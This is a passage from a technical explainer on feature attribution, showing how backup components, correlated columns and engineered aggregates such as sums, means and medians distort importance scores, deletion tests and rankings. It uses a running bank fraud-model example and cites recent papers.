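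$$\text{incompleteness}(K) = \bigl|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)\bigr| \quad \text{for every } K \subseteq C$$

The same test works for the maximum of sum and median. If the explanation lists only the sum, the explanation and the model both give 1 when nothing is removed. Removing the sum changes the explanation's output to 0 but leaves the model's at 1, so the incompleteness is 1. An explanation that lists both columns has an incompleteness of 0 for every choice of $K$.

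Checking every subset is impractical, since even 26 heads have about 67 million. The GPT-2 circuit passed the easier versions of the test, with low scores for random subsets and whole classes of heads. It failed the hardest version, a search for bad cases, which found subsets with scores of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original margin.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) try to find the missing components directly in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*. They sort connections into OR, AND and ADDER gates, which behave like the maximum, minimum and sum. A faithful circuit needs only one connection from each OR gate, but a complete one needs them all. Removing connections from a normal run can miss parts of an OR gate, while restoring them to a corrupted run can miss parts of an AND gate, so they do both. For the maximum, removing one column from the full row changes nothing, and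 adding it to the baseline row raises the score by 1. For the minimum, removing the column lowers the score by 1, and adding it changes nothing. Comparing these two runs for each column takes little compute and can reveal a feature that has a substitute.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, prove that measuring single components in the intact model may not distinguish an inactive backup from an irrelevant component. Their method measures each component's effect with the main components present and again with them removed, then ranks components by how much the effect grows. On the GPT-2 task, it ranked a known backup head above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. When they instead removed other sets of three heads that caused similar damage, the figure fell to 40%, so the backups responded to the loss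 of particular heads rather than to damage in general. Adding the heads the method found to the circuit cut its incompleteness from 0.47 to 0.24.

An analyst could do the same with a table by removing the top-ranked feature and rescoring the others. In the maximum model, the median's removal effect would rise from 0 to 1, while the effect of a column the model doesn't use would stay at 0.

*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the circuits that four models use to distinguish living from non-living things, then searched the remaining connections in the same way for a replacement. The best replacement circuit had a faithfulness below 0.001 in every model, compared with the standard of 0.85 for the original. A strong, compact backup circuit is therefore unlikely in these models, though a different search method might find one.

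Some components also work against the output, like customer E's low spending. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) found that a set of 79 heads kept about 60% of a model's margin, while a set of 189 did better on its own than the whole model. A subset can therefore perform about as well as the full model even though it leaves out both components that support the output and components that work against it.

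### When the output does change

The output can change even when the ranking is wrong. Customer B barely exceeds the threshold, so removing either night-time share or newness clears the flag, and the result doesn't show which should rank first. In the minimum model, removing either column brings the score to 0, so every ranking passes the test.

The replacement value can also change the output. If removed pixels are replaced with black, a ranking that favours bright pixels can do well whether or not the model depends on them most. Editing can also create unusual rows on which the model may behave arbitrarily, so changes in its output can be misleading.

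Removing a word can create evidence that was not in the original text. One model in Camburu and colleagues scores only the smell of a beer and links each opinion to the nearest aspect. For "Tastes horrible, peculiar smell", it returns −0.3 because of "peculiar". Removing "Tastes" leaves "smell" as the nearest aspect to "horrible", and the score drops to −1. This makes "Tastes" seem very important, although the model ignored the opinion about taste in the original review. Shapley values also give "Tastes" a larger magnitude than "peculiar", at 0.26 and −0.13 respectively.

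An explanation of the wrong quantity can also pass the deletion test. *Attribution Through the Decoder* (2026) studies models that convert raw coordinates into a final prediction such as an angle. Explanations of a raw coordinate sometimes scored better on this test than explanations of the final prediction, perhaps because the coordinate and the prediction depend on the same pixels. Saturation, interactions or side effects of masking could also explain the result. Deletion scores alone cannot distinguish these causes; that requires test cases where the correct explanation is known in advance.

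## How correlated features share importance

When several columns carry the same information, each can get a low importance score even though the model depends heavily on that information. How far the scores fall depends on the importance measure, how strongly the columns correlate, and how training divides the weight among them. Exact copies are the easiest case to analyze. Few tables contain them, but columns such as the sum and the median of the same payments can carry nearly the same information.

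### One column becomes m copies

Suppose the bank's table contains $m$ copies of spending level, and the fraud model gives each copy a weight of $w/m$, where $w = 2.0$. The copies always have the same value, so every real customer gets the same score as before.

In a linear model, a feature's Shapley value is its weight times the distance from the baseline. Each copy therefore gets

$$\phi_{\text{copy}} = \frac{w}{m}(x - b)$$

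The permutation importance of a standardised column is twice its squared weight, so each copy gets

$$\text{PI}_{\text{copy}} = 2\left(\frac{w}{m}\right)^2 = \frac{2w^2}{m^2}$$

The result also holds for nonlinear additive models. Gregorutti and colleagues prove that in any additive model, meaning one that sums one term per feature, a feature's permutation importance is twice the variance of its term. Dividing a term by $m$ therefore divides the feature's importance by $m^2$.

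A third measure is the rise in error after dropping the column and retraining. With only one spending column, the model loses the whole term, and squared error rises by $w^2 = 4.0$ if spending level is independent of the other features. With two or more copies, retraining shifts the dropped column's weight to the remaining copies, and the error does not rise.

| Copies | Attribution of each, customer A | Attributions of all copies together | Permutation importance of each | Rise in error after dropping one and retraining |
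|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 8.0 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.08 | 0 |

Night-time share and newness of account keep their attributions of 0.8 and 0.6 however many copies of spending level there are. With three copies, each copy ranks below night-time share on both attribution and permutation importance, and with four, each ranks below newness as well. With ten copies, customer A's removal count rises from 1 to 4, because night-time share, newness and two of the copies must be removed before the score drops below 1.65.

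The copies' attributions add up to 2.0 in every row because the model is linear. An interaction between features can change that total. In the earlier two-feature model, the score gained an extra 1.0 when spending level and night-time share were both at 1 or above, and the attributions were 2.5 and 1.3. If that model uses the average of two copies of spending level, the extra 1.0 requires all three columns, and each gets a third of it. The copies' combined attribution rises to 2.67, and night-time share's falls to 1.13 even though its column hasn't changed.

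Near-copies behave similarly under retraining. If two spending columns each have a weight of 1.0 and a correlation of $c$, dropping one and retraining raises squared error by $1 - c^2$. The increase is 0.75 at a correlation of 0.5, 0.19 at 0.9 and 0.02 at 0.99. The original model's attributions and permutation importance do not change with the correlation, since they depend only on the model's weights. A column can therefore have a sizeable score on both measures even when dropping it and retraining barely raises the error.

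### Groups of correlated columns

The examples above changed the number of copies without changing the information. In real data, each new column in a group usually adds some information. Gregorutti and colleagues work out the permutation importance for $p$ standardised, normally distributed columns that all have the same correlation $c$ with one another and the same covariance $\tau$ with the outcome.

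By symmetry, the best linear model gives every column the same weight $\alpha$. A column's covariance with the outcome comes from its own term, which contributes $\alpha$, and from the other $p - 1$ terms, which contribute $c\alpha$ each. So

$$\tau = \alpha + (p-1)c\,\alpha \quad\Rightarrow\quad \alpha = \frac{\tau}{1 - c + pc}$$

and the permutation importance of each column is

$$I = 2\alpha^2 = 2\left(\frac{\tau}{1 - c + pc}\right)^2$$

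As $c$ approaches 1, this becomes $2\tau^2/p^2$, the result for exact copies. The table uses $\tau = 0.7$, $c = 0.5$ and an outcome variance of 1.

| Columns in the group | Permutation importance of each | Share of the outcome's variance the group explains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 49% |
| 2 | 0.44 | 65% |
| 5 | 0.11 | 82% |
| 10 | 0.03 | 89% |
| 62 | 0.001 | 96% |

Each column in a group looks less important as the group as a whole explains more. Gregorutti and colleagues also trained random forests of 1,000 trees on groups of 2 to 62 columns, and the measured importance followed the formula.

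If we add a weak column that is independent of the group and has a covariance of 0.2 with the outcome, its importance is 0.08. It therefore ranks above every member of the ten-column group, although it explains only 4% of the variance and the group explains 89%. Toloşi and Lengauer had observed this effect in earlier simulations and named it "correlation bias". Gregorutti and colleagues credit them with finding that a strong predictor in a correlated group can rank below a weaker one outside it, and that the scores depend on the size of the group. The formula gives the exact value of the measure, so this is not a bias in the statistical sense, and collecting more data would not correct it.

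Removing a column can reverse the ranking. In one of Gregorutti and colleagues' examples, two columns with a correlation of 0.9 each have a covariance of 0.7 with the outcome, and four independent columns each have a covariance of 0.6. The formula gives each column in the pair an importance of 0.27 and each independent column 0.72. If someone drops one of the pair and retrains, the other's importance rises to 0.98, which puts it first, while a ranking made once at the start would put it fifth.

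Gregorutti and colleagues recommend recomputing importance after every elimination. They tested this on simulated data with 100 rows and 200 columns, six of them relevant. When only two columns were left, the model misclassified 4.2% of cases if they had recomputed the ranking at each step and 23% if they had not. The correlations in that simulation were small.

Negative correlation has the opposite effect. If two uncorrelated columns each have a covariance of 0.3 with the outcome, each has an importance of 0.18. If their correlation is −0.5 instead, each column's importance rises to 0.72. Each column partly masks the other's effect, so the model needs larger weights than it would if the columns were uncorrelated.

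### How training divides the weight

When features are exact copies, only their total weight affects the predictions. Two copies of spending level could have weights of 1.0 and 1.0, or 2.0 and 0, and every customer would get the same score. Customer A's attributions would be 1.0 and 1.0 in the first case and 2.0 and 0 in the second, and both would be correct. Both splits fit the data equally well, so the training method determines which one the model learns.

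Ridge regression adds a penalty proportional to the sum of squared weights. If two features are exact copies, weights of 1.0 and 1.0 give the same predictions as weights of 2.0 and 0, but their squares sum to 2 instead of 4. An equal split always has the smallest penalty, so ridge regression shares the weight equally among exact copies.

Lasso regression penalises the sum of absolute weights, which is 2 for both splits, so the choice between exact copies depends on details of the fitting algorithm. Between near-copies, lasso tends to keep whichever fits the sample slightly better. Gregorutti and colleagues cite earlier work in which lasso discarded most of a set of correlated features and kept one at random.

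Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, treat this as a rule and assume that lasso keeps exactly one column of a group at any positive correlation. That is too strong. Suppose lasso minimises half the squared error plus $\lambda$ times the sum of absolute weights, and two columns have covariances $\tau_1 \ge \tau_2$ with the outcome. It keeps both if

$$\tau_2 - \lambda > c\,(\tau_1 - \lambda)$$

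With covariances of 0.70 and 0.68 and $\lambda = 0.1$, both columns stay in the model until their correlation reaches about 0.97.

Random forests spread importance across copies of a feature because they train each tree independently on a random sample of rows and consider only a random subset of columns at each split, so each copy is used in some splits. Caraker and colleagues estimate that the ratio of the most-used copy's importance to another copy's approaches 1 as the number of trees $T$ grows, with a gap of order $1/\sqrt{T}$.

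### First-mover bias in boosting

Gradient boosting also builds many trees, but in sequence. Each new tree predicts the residuals, the errors left by the previous trees. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) argue in *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* that this process favours whichever correlated column the model happens to choose first. The first tree removes part of the columns' shared signal, which makes every column in the group less useful. But the column chosen first keeps a slight advantage in predicting the remaining errors, and this advantage builds up over many trees.

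An experiment tested this idea by measuring how much of a group's importance went to its highest-ranked column. The group had five columns with pairwise correlations of 0.9, and each contributed equally to the outcome. Adding trees to a single model kept increasing the top column's share. The share stayed flat when the same number of trees was divided among independently trained models and their attributions were averaged.

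They also measured how well importance rankings agreed between repeated runs, using data with 50 columns in ten groups. The table gives the average rank correlation over 50 runs, where 1 means identical rankings. The large model had about 15,000 trees.

| Correlation within groups | Best of 30 tuned models | One very large model | Average over independent models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.972 | 0.955 | 0.975 |
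| 0.5 | 0.974 | 0.967 | 0.979 |
| 0.7 | 0.967 | 0.958 | 0.978 |
| 0.9 | 0.958 | 0.938 | 0.978 |
| 0.95 | 0.952 | 0.927 | 0.980 |

Single models become less consistent at high correlations, while the average does not. The very large model is already 0.020 less consistent than the average when the columns are uncorrelated, and first-mover bias cannot explain that gap. Overfitting may be part of the reason, since the large model also predicted worse. The gap widens to 0.053 at a correlation of 0.95, which is better evidence of first-mover bias.

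The proposed mechanism is less certain than the concentration of importance in one column. In a linear version of boosting, fitting one column gives the other the advantage at the next step. Suppose the outcome is $A + B$, the two standardized columns have a correlation of 0.9, and each step subtracts a tenth of the best fit. After one step on $A$, the residual has a covariance of 1.71 with $A$ and 1.73 with $B$, so the next step would choose $B$. Trees split columns at thresholds and can behave differently, but the argument about residuals does not by itself explain why the first column stays ahead.

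The effect is also smaller than the theory predicts. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, a simplified model of boosting implies that the first column should get $1/(1-\rho^2)$ times as many splits as the others, where $\rho$ is the correlation. At a correlation of 0.9, that is 5.3 times as many, but the measured ratios were between 1.3 and 2.5, depending on tree depth. With trees of depth 10, the ratio was already 2.2 at a correlation of only 0.3. Much of the imbalance in those trees therefore had little to do with correlation.

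The instability can still be large in practice. In a breast cancer dataset with 30 columns, 21 pairs of columns have correlations above 0.9 in absolute value. Retraining the best tuned model on the same data gave rankings with an average agreement of only 0.376, compared with 0.925 when the first-mover study averaged attributions over a diverse set of models.

Caraker and colleagues acknowledge that when a model uses column A and ignores its near-copy B, an attribution that gives importance only to A is legitimate, so equal sharing is not automatically correct. Their accuracy score for the simulations rewards equal division by definition, so it cannot show that equal division is right. The agreement between runs does not depend on treating equal division as correct.

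### The attribution impossibility theorem

*The Attribution Impossibility* turns this instability into a theorem about rankings. It defines three properties:

- **Faithful:** if the model gives feature $j$ a higher importance than feature $k$, the ranking puts $j$ above $k$.
- **Stable:** the same ranking applies to every model that the training procedure could produce.
- **Complete:** the ranking puts one feature above the other in every pair, with no ties.

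The theorem is that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete if training can produce models that give opposite orders of importance to features within a correlated group. Suppose one model gives $j$ a higher importance than $k$, and another does the reverse. A complete ranking has to put one of them first, say $j$. If it is stable, it also puts $j$ first for the second model. But a ranking that is faithful to the second model has to put $k$ first, which is a contradiction.

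In the theorem, a "complete" ranking orders every feature without ties, which is different from output-completeness and additive completeness. A tie-free ranking of all 280 OCBC features would be complete in this sense even if the ten features shown to the analyst failed the deletion check. A list that includes two tied features would not be, though it can account for the whole decision. The theorem therefore does not limit how much of a model's output an explanation can cover.

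How much this instability matters also depends on what the ranking is for. An analyst who wants to know why the live model flagged a customer needs a ranking that is faithful to that model, even if a retrained model would have a different one. Someone who wants to name the most important predictor of fraud in general needs a stable ranking, and so has to accept ties between interchangeable columns, for example by averaging over many models.

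Caraker and colleagues trained 20 boosted models with different random seeds on each of 77 public datasets. They counted a dataset as unstable if, for at least one pair of columns with a correlation above 0.5 in absolute value, more than 10% of the models disagreed with the majority about which column was more important. Of the 77 datasets, 52 (68%) were unstable. The rate was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 columns and 93% for those with 20 or more.

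A table counts toward the 68% if it has even one unstable pair of features, and a wide table has many pairs, so the figure does not mean that most rankings are unreliable throughout. Caraker and colleagues think the true share is higher because 20 models can miss some unstable pairs. But they give the survey's chance of detecting such a pair as 60% in one passage and 32% in another, so the size of any correction is unclear.

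The ranking of two highly correlated columns is unstable only if they are also about equally important. In the breast cancer data, "worst perimeter" and "worst area" have a correlation of 0.98 and a flip rate of 48%, close to chance. "Mean area" and "mean concave points" have a correlation of 0.82, but one is clearly more important, and their flip rate is only 2%. A dataset of 32,581 loans had three correlated pairs and no unstable pairs.

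Instability can also affect explanations of individual decisions. In a simulation of 10,000 loan applications, Caraker and colleagues included five income columns, such as salary and bonus, with correlations of 0.7. They trained 25 models and identified the top reason for each denial. For 43% of the 6,602 denied applicants, the top reason depended on which model they used.

Instability also depends on the importance measure. On the breast cancer data, 41% of all column pairs were unstable by SHAP and 91% by permutation importance. It also requires some randomness in training. When Caraker and colleagues switched off the random sampling of rows and columns, every seed produced the same ranking. Training on different subsets of the data made the rankings disagree again.

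### When correlation raises importance

Correlation can also make a column look too important, as Hooker and Mentch found with random forests. In *Challenges in Variable Importance Ranking Under Correlation*, Liang, Jemielita and colleagues (2024) repeated Hooker and Mentch's ten-column simulation with 1,000 datasets for each setting. As the correlation between two equally weighted columns rose, random-forest permutation importance ranked both too high. In another version, one of the two columns had no effect on the outcome, but it still ranked too high once the correlation reached 0.5.

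These results seem to contradict Gregorutti and colleagues, but the two simulations keep different things fixed. Gregorutti and colleagues fix each column's covariance with the outcome. When two columns become more correlated, their weights have to shrink to $\tau/(1+c)$, and importance falls. Liang and colleagues fix the weights at 1 instead, so each column's covariance with the outcome grows with the correlation. Substituting $\tau = 1 + c$ into the formula gives

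$$I = 2\left(\frac{1+c}{1+c}\right)^2 = 2$$

at every correlation. A correct linear model therefore shows no change, and the higher scores come from the random forest. Part of the reason is that shuffling creates rows unlike the forest's training data. A forest also considers only some columns at each split, so a useless column can stand in for a useful one that is not available.

One proposed correction is to replace the column with a "knockoff" instead of shuffling it. A knockoff is an artificial column that correlates with the other columns just as the original does, but has no link of its own to the outcome. It should also be as different from the original as possible. Liang and colleagues prove that when two columns have a correlation $c$ above 0.5, a knockoff of either one must correlate with its original. That correlation is $2c - 1$, so it is 0.8 when $c$ is 0.9.

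Replacing a column with one so similar to it removes little information. In a linear model with a weight of 1, the importance is 2.0 when the correlation $c$ is at most 0.5 and $4(1-c)$ when it is higher, so it falls to 0.4 at a correlation of 0.9. Liang and colleagues saw the same kind of drop in their simulations, even with a correctly specified linear model. The knockoff correction prevents some impossible rows but again gives correlated columns low scores.

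### Credit for a column the model never uses

Shapley values raise a similar choice between removing a column's value and removing its information. The choice concerns $v(S)$, the output when only the features in $S$ are known. Bhattacharjee and colleagues define the two common options. Interventional Shapley values draw the unknown features without regard to the known ones:

$$v_{\text{int}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\text{rest}})\bigr]$$

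Conditional Shapley values, which Bhattacharjee and colleagues call observational, draw them only from cases that match the known values:

$$v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr]$$

For example, suppose the fraud model gives spending level its full weight of 2.0 and ignores an added near-copy of it. The two columns are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.95, and customer A has a value of 1 in both. The other two features are independent of these columns, so the calculation can leave them out.

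| | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Output with neither column known | 0 | 0 |
| Output with only spending level known | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Output with only the near-copy known | 0 | 1.9 |
| Output with both known | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Attribution of spending level | 2.0 | 1.05 |
| Attribution of the near-copy | 0 | 0.95 |

If the near-copy is 1, spending level is 0.95 on average, and the expected output is 1.9. The near-copy therefore adds 1.9 if it comes first in the order and nothing if it comes after spending level. Its average contribution is 0.95, even though the model never uses it.

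Both answers are correct. The interventional value measures how the model's calculation responds to a column, and the conditional value measures how much information the column carries about the output. Someone testing the conditional ranking by removal could easily misread the result, because replacing the near-copy with its mean leaves customer A's score at 3.4, which would make a correctly calculated attribution of 0.95 look wrong.

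An advantage of conditional values is that exact copies each get 1.0 whether the model uses one, the other or both, because all three models give the same outputs on real rows. This removes the difference between ridge and lasso. But the copies now tie, so ranking one above the other is still arbitrary. Caraker and colleagues likewise conclude that their theorem still applies to conditional SHAP when the features have equal causal effects.

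In practice, interventional values are more common, because it is hard to draw from matching cases.

### Whether a low score justifies dropping a feature

Deleting several low-scoring columns at once can reduce accuracy, even if deleting any one of them would not. When the bank has ten copies of spending level, all with the same low score, it can drop one or even nine and retrain without increasing squared error, but dropping all ten raises the error by 4.0. A column with a high score can also be redundant. When there are two copies, each ranks above night-time share, yet the bank could drop either one without losing accuracy.

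Even a single column with an average attribution of zero may not be safe to drop, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues' earlier example of data on a ring showed. To fix this, they suggest shuffling every column independently before calculating the SHAP values. The shuffled rows cover combinations missing from the real data, so the model's use of a feature there can no longer go undetected. If a feature's attribution is zero at every combination that shuffling can produce, the model's output does not depend on that feature at any of them, including the real rows.

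For small but non-zero scores, they prove a bound. Let the model's output lie between 0 and 1, and let $\epsilon$ be the feature's mean absolute attribution on the shuffled distribution. Then there is a function $g$ that does not use the feature and satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(f(X^*) - g(X^*))^2\bigr] < d^2\epsilon$$

where $X^*$ is a shuffled row and $d$ is the number of features. They prove a similar bound for KernelSHAP, the most popular way to estimate SHAP values, with an extra term for sampling error. It holds even if KernelSHAP's estimates are far from the true Shapley values.

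For a table with many features, the bound is too loose to help much. To guarantee a mean squared difference below 0.01, $\epsilon$ can be as high as 0.0011 with three features but would have to be below 0.00000013 with OCBC's 280. The bound also averages over shuffled rows, few of which resemble real customers when columns are strongly correlated. It covers dropping only one feature, so it does not justify dropping every feature below a certain score. Bhattacharjee and colleagues present it as a way to make a common practice sounder and say there are better methods for eliminating features.

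Zheng and Raskutti (2026), in *MinShap*, ask whether a column adds any information about the outcome once all the others are available. They measure a column's contribution by how much it reduces prediction error when added to a set of other columns. A Shapley value averages this contribution over all orders in which the columns can be added, while MinShap takes the minimum.

One example is a chain in which column 1 influences column 2, column 2 influences column 3, and column 3 influences the outcome. Each step adds independent noise with a variance of 1. Once column 3 is known, the other two columns don't help predict the outcome.

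| Column | Average contribution (Shapley value) | Minimum contribution (MinShap) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.83 | 1 |

The Shapley values give credit to columns 1 and 2 because each is useful when column 3 is missing. The minimum correctly shows that both are redundant.

For this to work in general, a column that adds nothing to one set of columns must also add nothing to any larger set that contains it. Zheng and Raskutti call this null monotonicity and prove it under standard assumptions about the causal structure of the data. Some interactions violate it. If the outcome depends only on whether two coin flips match, the two flips together determine the outcome, but each is useless by itself, so the minimum is zero for both.

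In four simulated settings with 20 columns and 3,000 rows, MinShap selected columns more consistently than dropping each column once and retraining. The average overlap between selections was 0.78 to 0.98 for MinShap and 0.67 to 0.74 for the simpler method. With small samples, however, MinShap missed more of the useful columns, and the simpler method did better overall.

Dropping more columns can also reduce accuracy. On California house price data, MinShap with a boosted model kept four of eight columns, with a squared error of 0.328, compared with 0.326 for the seven columns the simpler method kept. With a random forest, MinShap kept only three columns, and its error was about 8% higher (0.346 instead of 0.320).

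Exact copies cause a more basic problem, because MinShap marks all of them as redundant. If there are two copies of spending level, whichever comes first reduces squared error by 4.0 and the other reduces it by nothing. The minimum is therefore zero for both, and deleting both would remove spending level from the model. Zheng and Raskutti exclude this case by assuming that only one smallest set of columns predicts as well as the full table. A bank with many near-copies can't rely on that assumption, so it would have to drop one redundant column, retrain and test the rest again, much as Gregorutti and colleagues recompute the ranking after each elimination.

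## Sums, means and medians of the same quantity

Near-copies usually get into a table by design. A bank usually starts with one series of raw records, such as a customer's payments, and computes many columns from it, including the total, average, median and largest payment. Each column computed this way is called an engineered aggregate.

### One series, many columns

The Deep Feature Synthesis algorithm builds such columns automatically from linked database tables. It combines transform functions, which change single values (a date into an hour, for example), with aggregation functions, which summarise many records (all payments on a card into a sum), by feeding the output of one function into another. *Neural Feature Learning From Relational Database* (2018) gives an example in which a user has two groups of product prices, 10 and 20 in the first and 10 and 5 in the second. Averaging the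 maximum of each group gives (20 + 10) / 2 = 15. Taking the maximum of the group averages, 15 and 7.5, also gives 15, so two columns with different names hold the same number for this user.

*Solving the "false positives" problem in fraud prediction* (Wedge, Kanter and colleagues, 2017) applied the algorithm to card payments at the Spanish bank BBVA, producing 236 columns per transaction. Of these, 93 came from the transaction's own details and 143 from the card's history, including the mean and standard deviation of past amounts and the numbers of different merchants, merchant categories, countries and currencies. When models were set to catch at least 89% of frauds, 41% of alerts were real frauds for the model with the historical columns, compared with 19% for the model without them. Banks therefore have good reason to add aggregates, even overlapping ones. *RDBLearn* (2026) still uses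 the method, generating its columns with Featuretools, the open-source version of the algorithm.

The Python library tsfresh is a popular choice for time series. *Time Series FeatuRe Extraction on basis of Scalable Hypothesis tests* (Christ, Braun and colleagues, 2018) reports that it combines 63 methods of describing a series and computes 794 columns per series by default. A bank with one series for incoming payments and one for outgoing payments would get 1,588 columns. The number has no upper limit, because every combination of a function and a parameter setting makes one column, according to the library's manual page, *Feature extraction settings*. Even the smallest preset contains the length, the mean and the sum, although the sum is the product of the other two. It also contains both the standard deviation and its square, the variance.

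In *An Empirical Evaluation of Time-Series Feature Sets*, Henderson and Fulcher (2021) measured how much the features in time-series libraries overlap. They computed the features for 895 series from fields such as finance, medicine and astrophysics, then used principal components analysis to replace the features with a smaller number of weighted sums that retain as much of the variance as possible.

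| Library | Columns | Components that hold 90% of the variance |
|---|---|---|
| TSFEL | 390 | 4 |
| tsfresh | 779 (745 after filtering) | 55 |
| catch22 | 22 | 11 |

Much of the overlap comes from Fourier coefficients, which measure how strongly a series fluctuates at different frequencies. They make up two thirds of TSFEL's columns and half of tsfresh's. The columns in catch22 overlap less because similar features were grouped and few were kept from each group. Four columns might not be enough to replace TSFEL's 390 in a fraud model, because the signs of fraud could be in the 10% of the variance that they leave out.

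Redundant columns often remain in the final model. tsfresh includes a filter, but it tests each column's relation to the outcome, so two near-copies of a useful column will usually both pass. The filter also needs labelled outcomes, so *Unsupervised Feature Construction for Anomaly Detection in Time Series* (2025) kept the maximum number of columns. Filtering may not improve accuracy, either. *Bake off redux* (2023), a review of time-series classifiers, cites a comparison in which the best pipeline used the full tsfresh set without selection.

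### How closely the aggregates agree

If every customer has the same number of records $n$, then

$$\text{sum} = n \times \text{mean}$$

and standardising both columns removes the factor $n$. The sum and the mean are then exact copies, with a correlation of 1.

The mean and the median differ slightly because of chance variation in the records. Suppose each customer has a typical payment level, which varies across customers with variance $\tau^2$, and the customer's $n$ records are normally distributed around that level with variance $\sigma^2$. Let $M$ be the customer's mean and $D$ the median. The median equals the mean plus a remainder $R$, where $R$ is the median of the records' deviations from their own mean:

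$$D = M + R$$

In normally distributed data, a sample's mean is independent of the deviations around it, so $R$ is independent of $M$. The covariance of $M$ and $D$ is therefore just the variance of $M$, and

$$\text{corr}(M, D) = \frac{\text{var}(M)}{\sqrt{\text{var}(M)\,\text{var}(D)}} = \sqrt{\frac{\text{var}(M)}{\text{var}(D)}}$$

Both variances contain the spread between customers. The median adds about $\pi/2$ times as much sampling noise as the mean:

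$$\text{var}(M) = \tau^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n} \qquad\qquad \text{var}(D) \approx \tau^2 + \frac{\pi\sigma^2}{2n}$$

With 30 records per customer and $\tau^2 = \sigma^2 = 1$, the mean and median have variances of 1.033 and 1.052, and their correlation is 0.99. With only five records per customer, the correlation is still 0.97. With 30 records but ten times as much variance within customers as between them, it falls to 0.94. If all customers had the same typical level, only sampling noise would remain, and the correlation would be about 0.80.

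Sums over different periods also overlap. OCBC's columns summarise the past 7 to 180 days, and the last 7 days are part of the last 180. If daily amounts follow the same model with equal variances, the 7-day and 180-day sums have a correlation of 0.94. A ratio of the amounts in the two periods, like the one in OCBC's typical explanation entry, is less correlated with either sum because the customer's general level cancels out.

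### When the columns part

Payment amounts are usually skewed, with many small payments and a few large ones, which pulls the mean above the median. If the logarithms of a customer's payments are normally distributed with standard deviation $s$, the long-run mean is $e^{s^2/2}$ times the median. When $s$ is the same for all customers, the mean column is a constant multiple of the median column. The ratio varies when customers differ in skew. For example, two customers with a median payment of $50 have means of $57 and $154 if their values of $s$ are 0.5 and 1.5.

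Outliers affect the sum, mean and maximum more than the median. A customer who makes 30 payments of $50 has a sum of $1,500 and a mean, median and maximum of $50. If one of the payments is $4,000 instead, the sum rises to $5,450, the mean to $182 and the maximum to $4,000, while the median stays at $50.

When the number of records varies between customers, the sum of a quantity is not proportional to its mean. A customer with 100 payments of $15 and one with three payments of $500 both spend $1,500, but their means are $15 and $500. If the number of payments and the mean payment are independent and their logarithms have equal variance, the logarithms of the sum and the mean have a correlation of only 0.71.

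A high correlation across all customers can hide these differences. The standardised mean and median may be nearly equal for most customers but differ widely for the few who made one unusual payment, and those few matter most in a fraud model. An analyst who drops the median because its correlation with the mean is 0.99 also loses the gap between the two, which may be the best sign of a sudden large transfer.

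### The spending column in m copies

Where the columns agree, they make an explanation look longer without changing any decision. Suppose again that the fraud model spreads its weight of 2.0 equally over $m$ copies of spending level. The table gives the results for customer A, who scores 3.4 against a threshold of 1.65.

| Copies of spending level | Columns in the model | Share of total attribution, each copy | Removal count | Share of columns removed | Fewest features that keep the flag |
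|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 59% | 1 | 33% | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 29% | 2 | 50% | 2 |
| 4 | 6 | 15% | 3 | 50% | 3 |
| 10 | 12 | 5.9% | 4 | 33% | 4 |
| 20 | 22 | 2.9% | 6 | 27% | 5 |

With 20 copies, each has an attribution of 0.1, so the test removes night-time share and newness first, which lowers the score to 2.0. Removing four copies of spending level then lowers it to 1.6, which ends the flag. The other 16 copies supply all of the remaining score. The explanation now seems to need six features, and the top two are not the main reason the customer was flagged. The number of features needed keeps growing with more copies, reaching 20 with 100 copies, because the test must always remove a little over 17.5% of the copies.

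The split into 20 copies makes the explanation six times as long by removal count, but more compact by two other measures. The share of columns removed falls from 33% with one copy to 27% with 20. The area under the curve of near-zero attributions, which Warnecke and colleagues use to measure sparsity, rises from 0.43 to 0.81, where a larger area means a sparser explanation.

A cut-off can hide the main reason for a score when that reason is split across many copies of a feature. Suppose the bank ignores any column with less than 5% of the total attribution. With ten copies, each has 5.9%, and all 12 columns count as important. With 20 copies, each has 2.9%, so the bank ignores all 20, even though together they hold 59% of the attribution. The two features it keeps, night-time share and newness, fail both checks from earlier. Removing them leaves a score of 2.0, and keeping only them gives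 1.4.

A fixed list of ten does better here. It would contain night-time share, newness and eight copies of spending level. Together they would cover 65% of the score, and the list would pass both checks. But the analyst would read eight entries that all mean the customer spends a lot.

Low scores can also be accurate. Suppose a different model puts the whole weight of 2.0 on one copy and zero on the other 19. That copy has an attribution of 2.0, the others have zero, and the removal count is 1. The 5% rule correctly classifies the 19 columns as unimportant. This model and the equal-weight model give the same outputs on real customers, but they differ when all the low-scoring columns are overwritten together. Customer A's score then falls from 3.4 to 1.4 in the equal-weight model and stays at 3.4 in this one.

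### Maximum and average file counts

Cutura and Prakash (2026), in *Smart Compaction*, report a real example of aggregates that can replace one another. Large data stores keep each table as many files, and small files accumulate over time and slow down some queries. Compaction (unrelated to the compactness of explanations) merges them into larger ones. Cutura and Prakash wanted to predict what fraction of a table's files compaction would eliminate.

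They simulated 2,376 tables, compacted them and recorded the result. They computed 17 columns from each table's metadata. These included the average, maximum, minimum and standard deviation of the number of files per partition (a section of a table). They trained a boosted-tree model on 80% of the tables and tested it on the rest. The table below gives $R^2$, the share of the outcome's variance that the model explained, after retraining on different sets of columns.

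| Columns used | $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| Maximum files per partition only | 0.970 |
| Maximum and average | 0.985 |
| Top three | 0.990 |
| Top ten | 0.985 |
| All 17 | 0.998 |
| Any 16 of the 17 | at least 0.988 |

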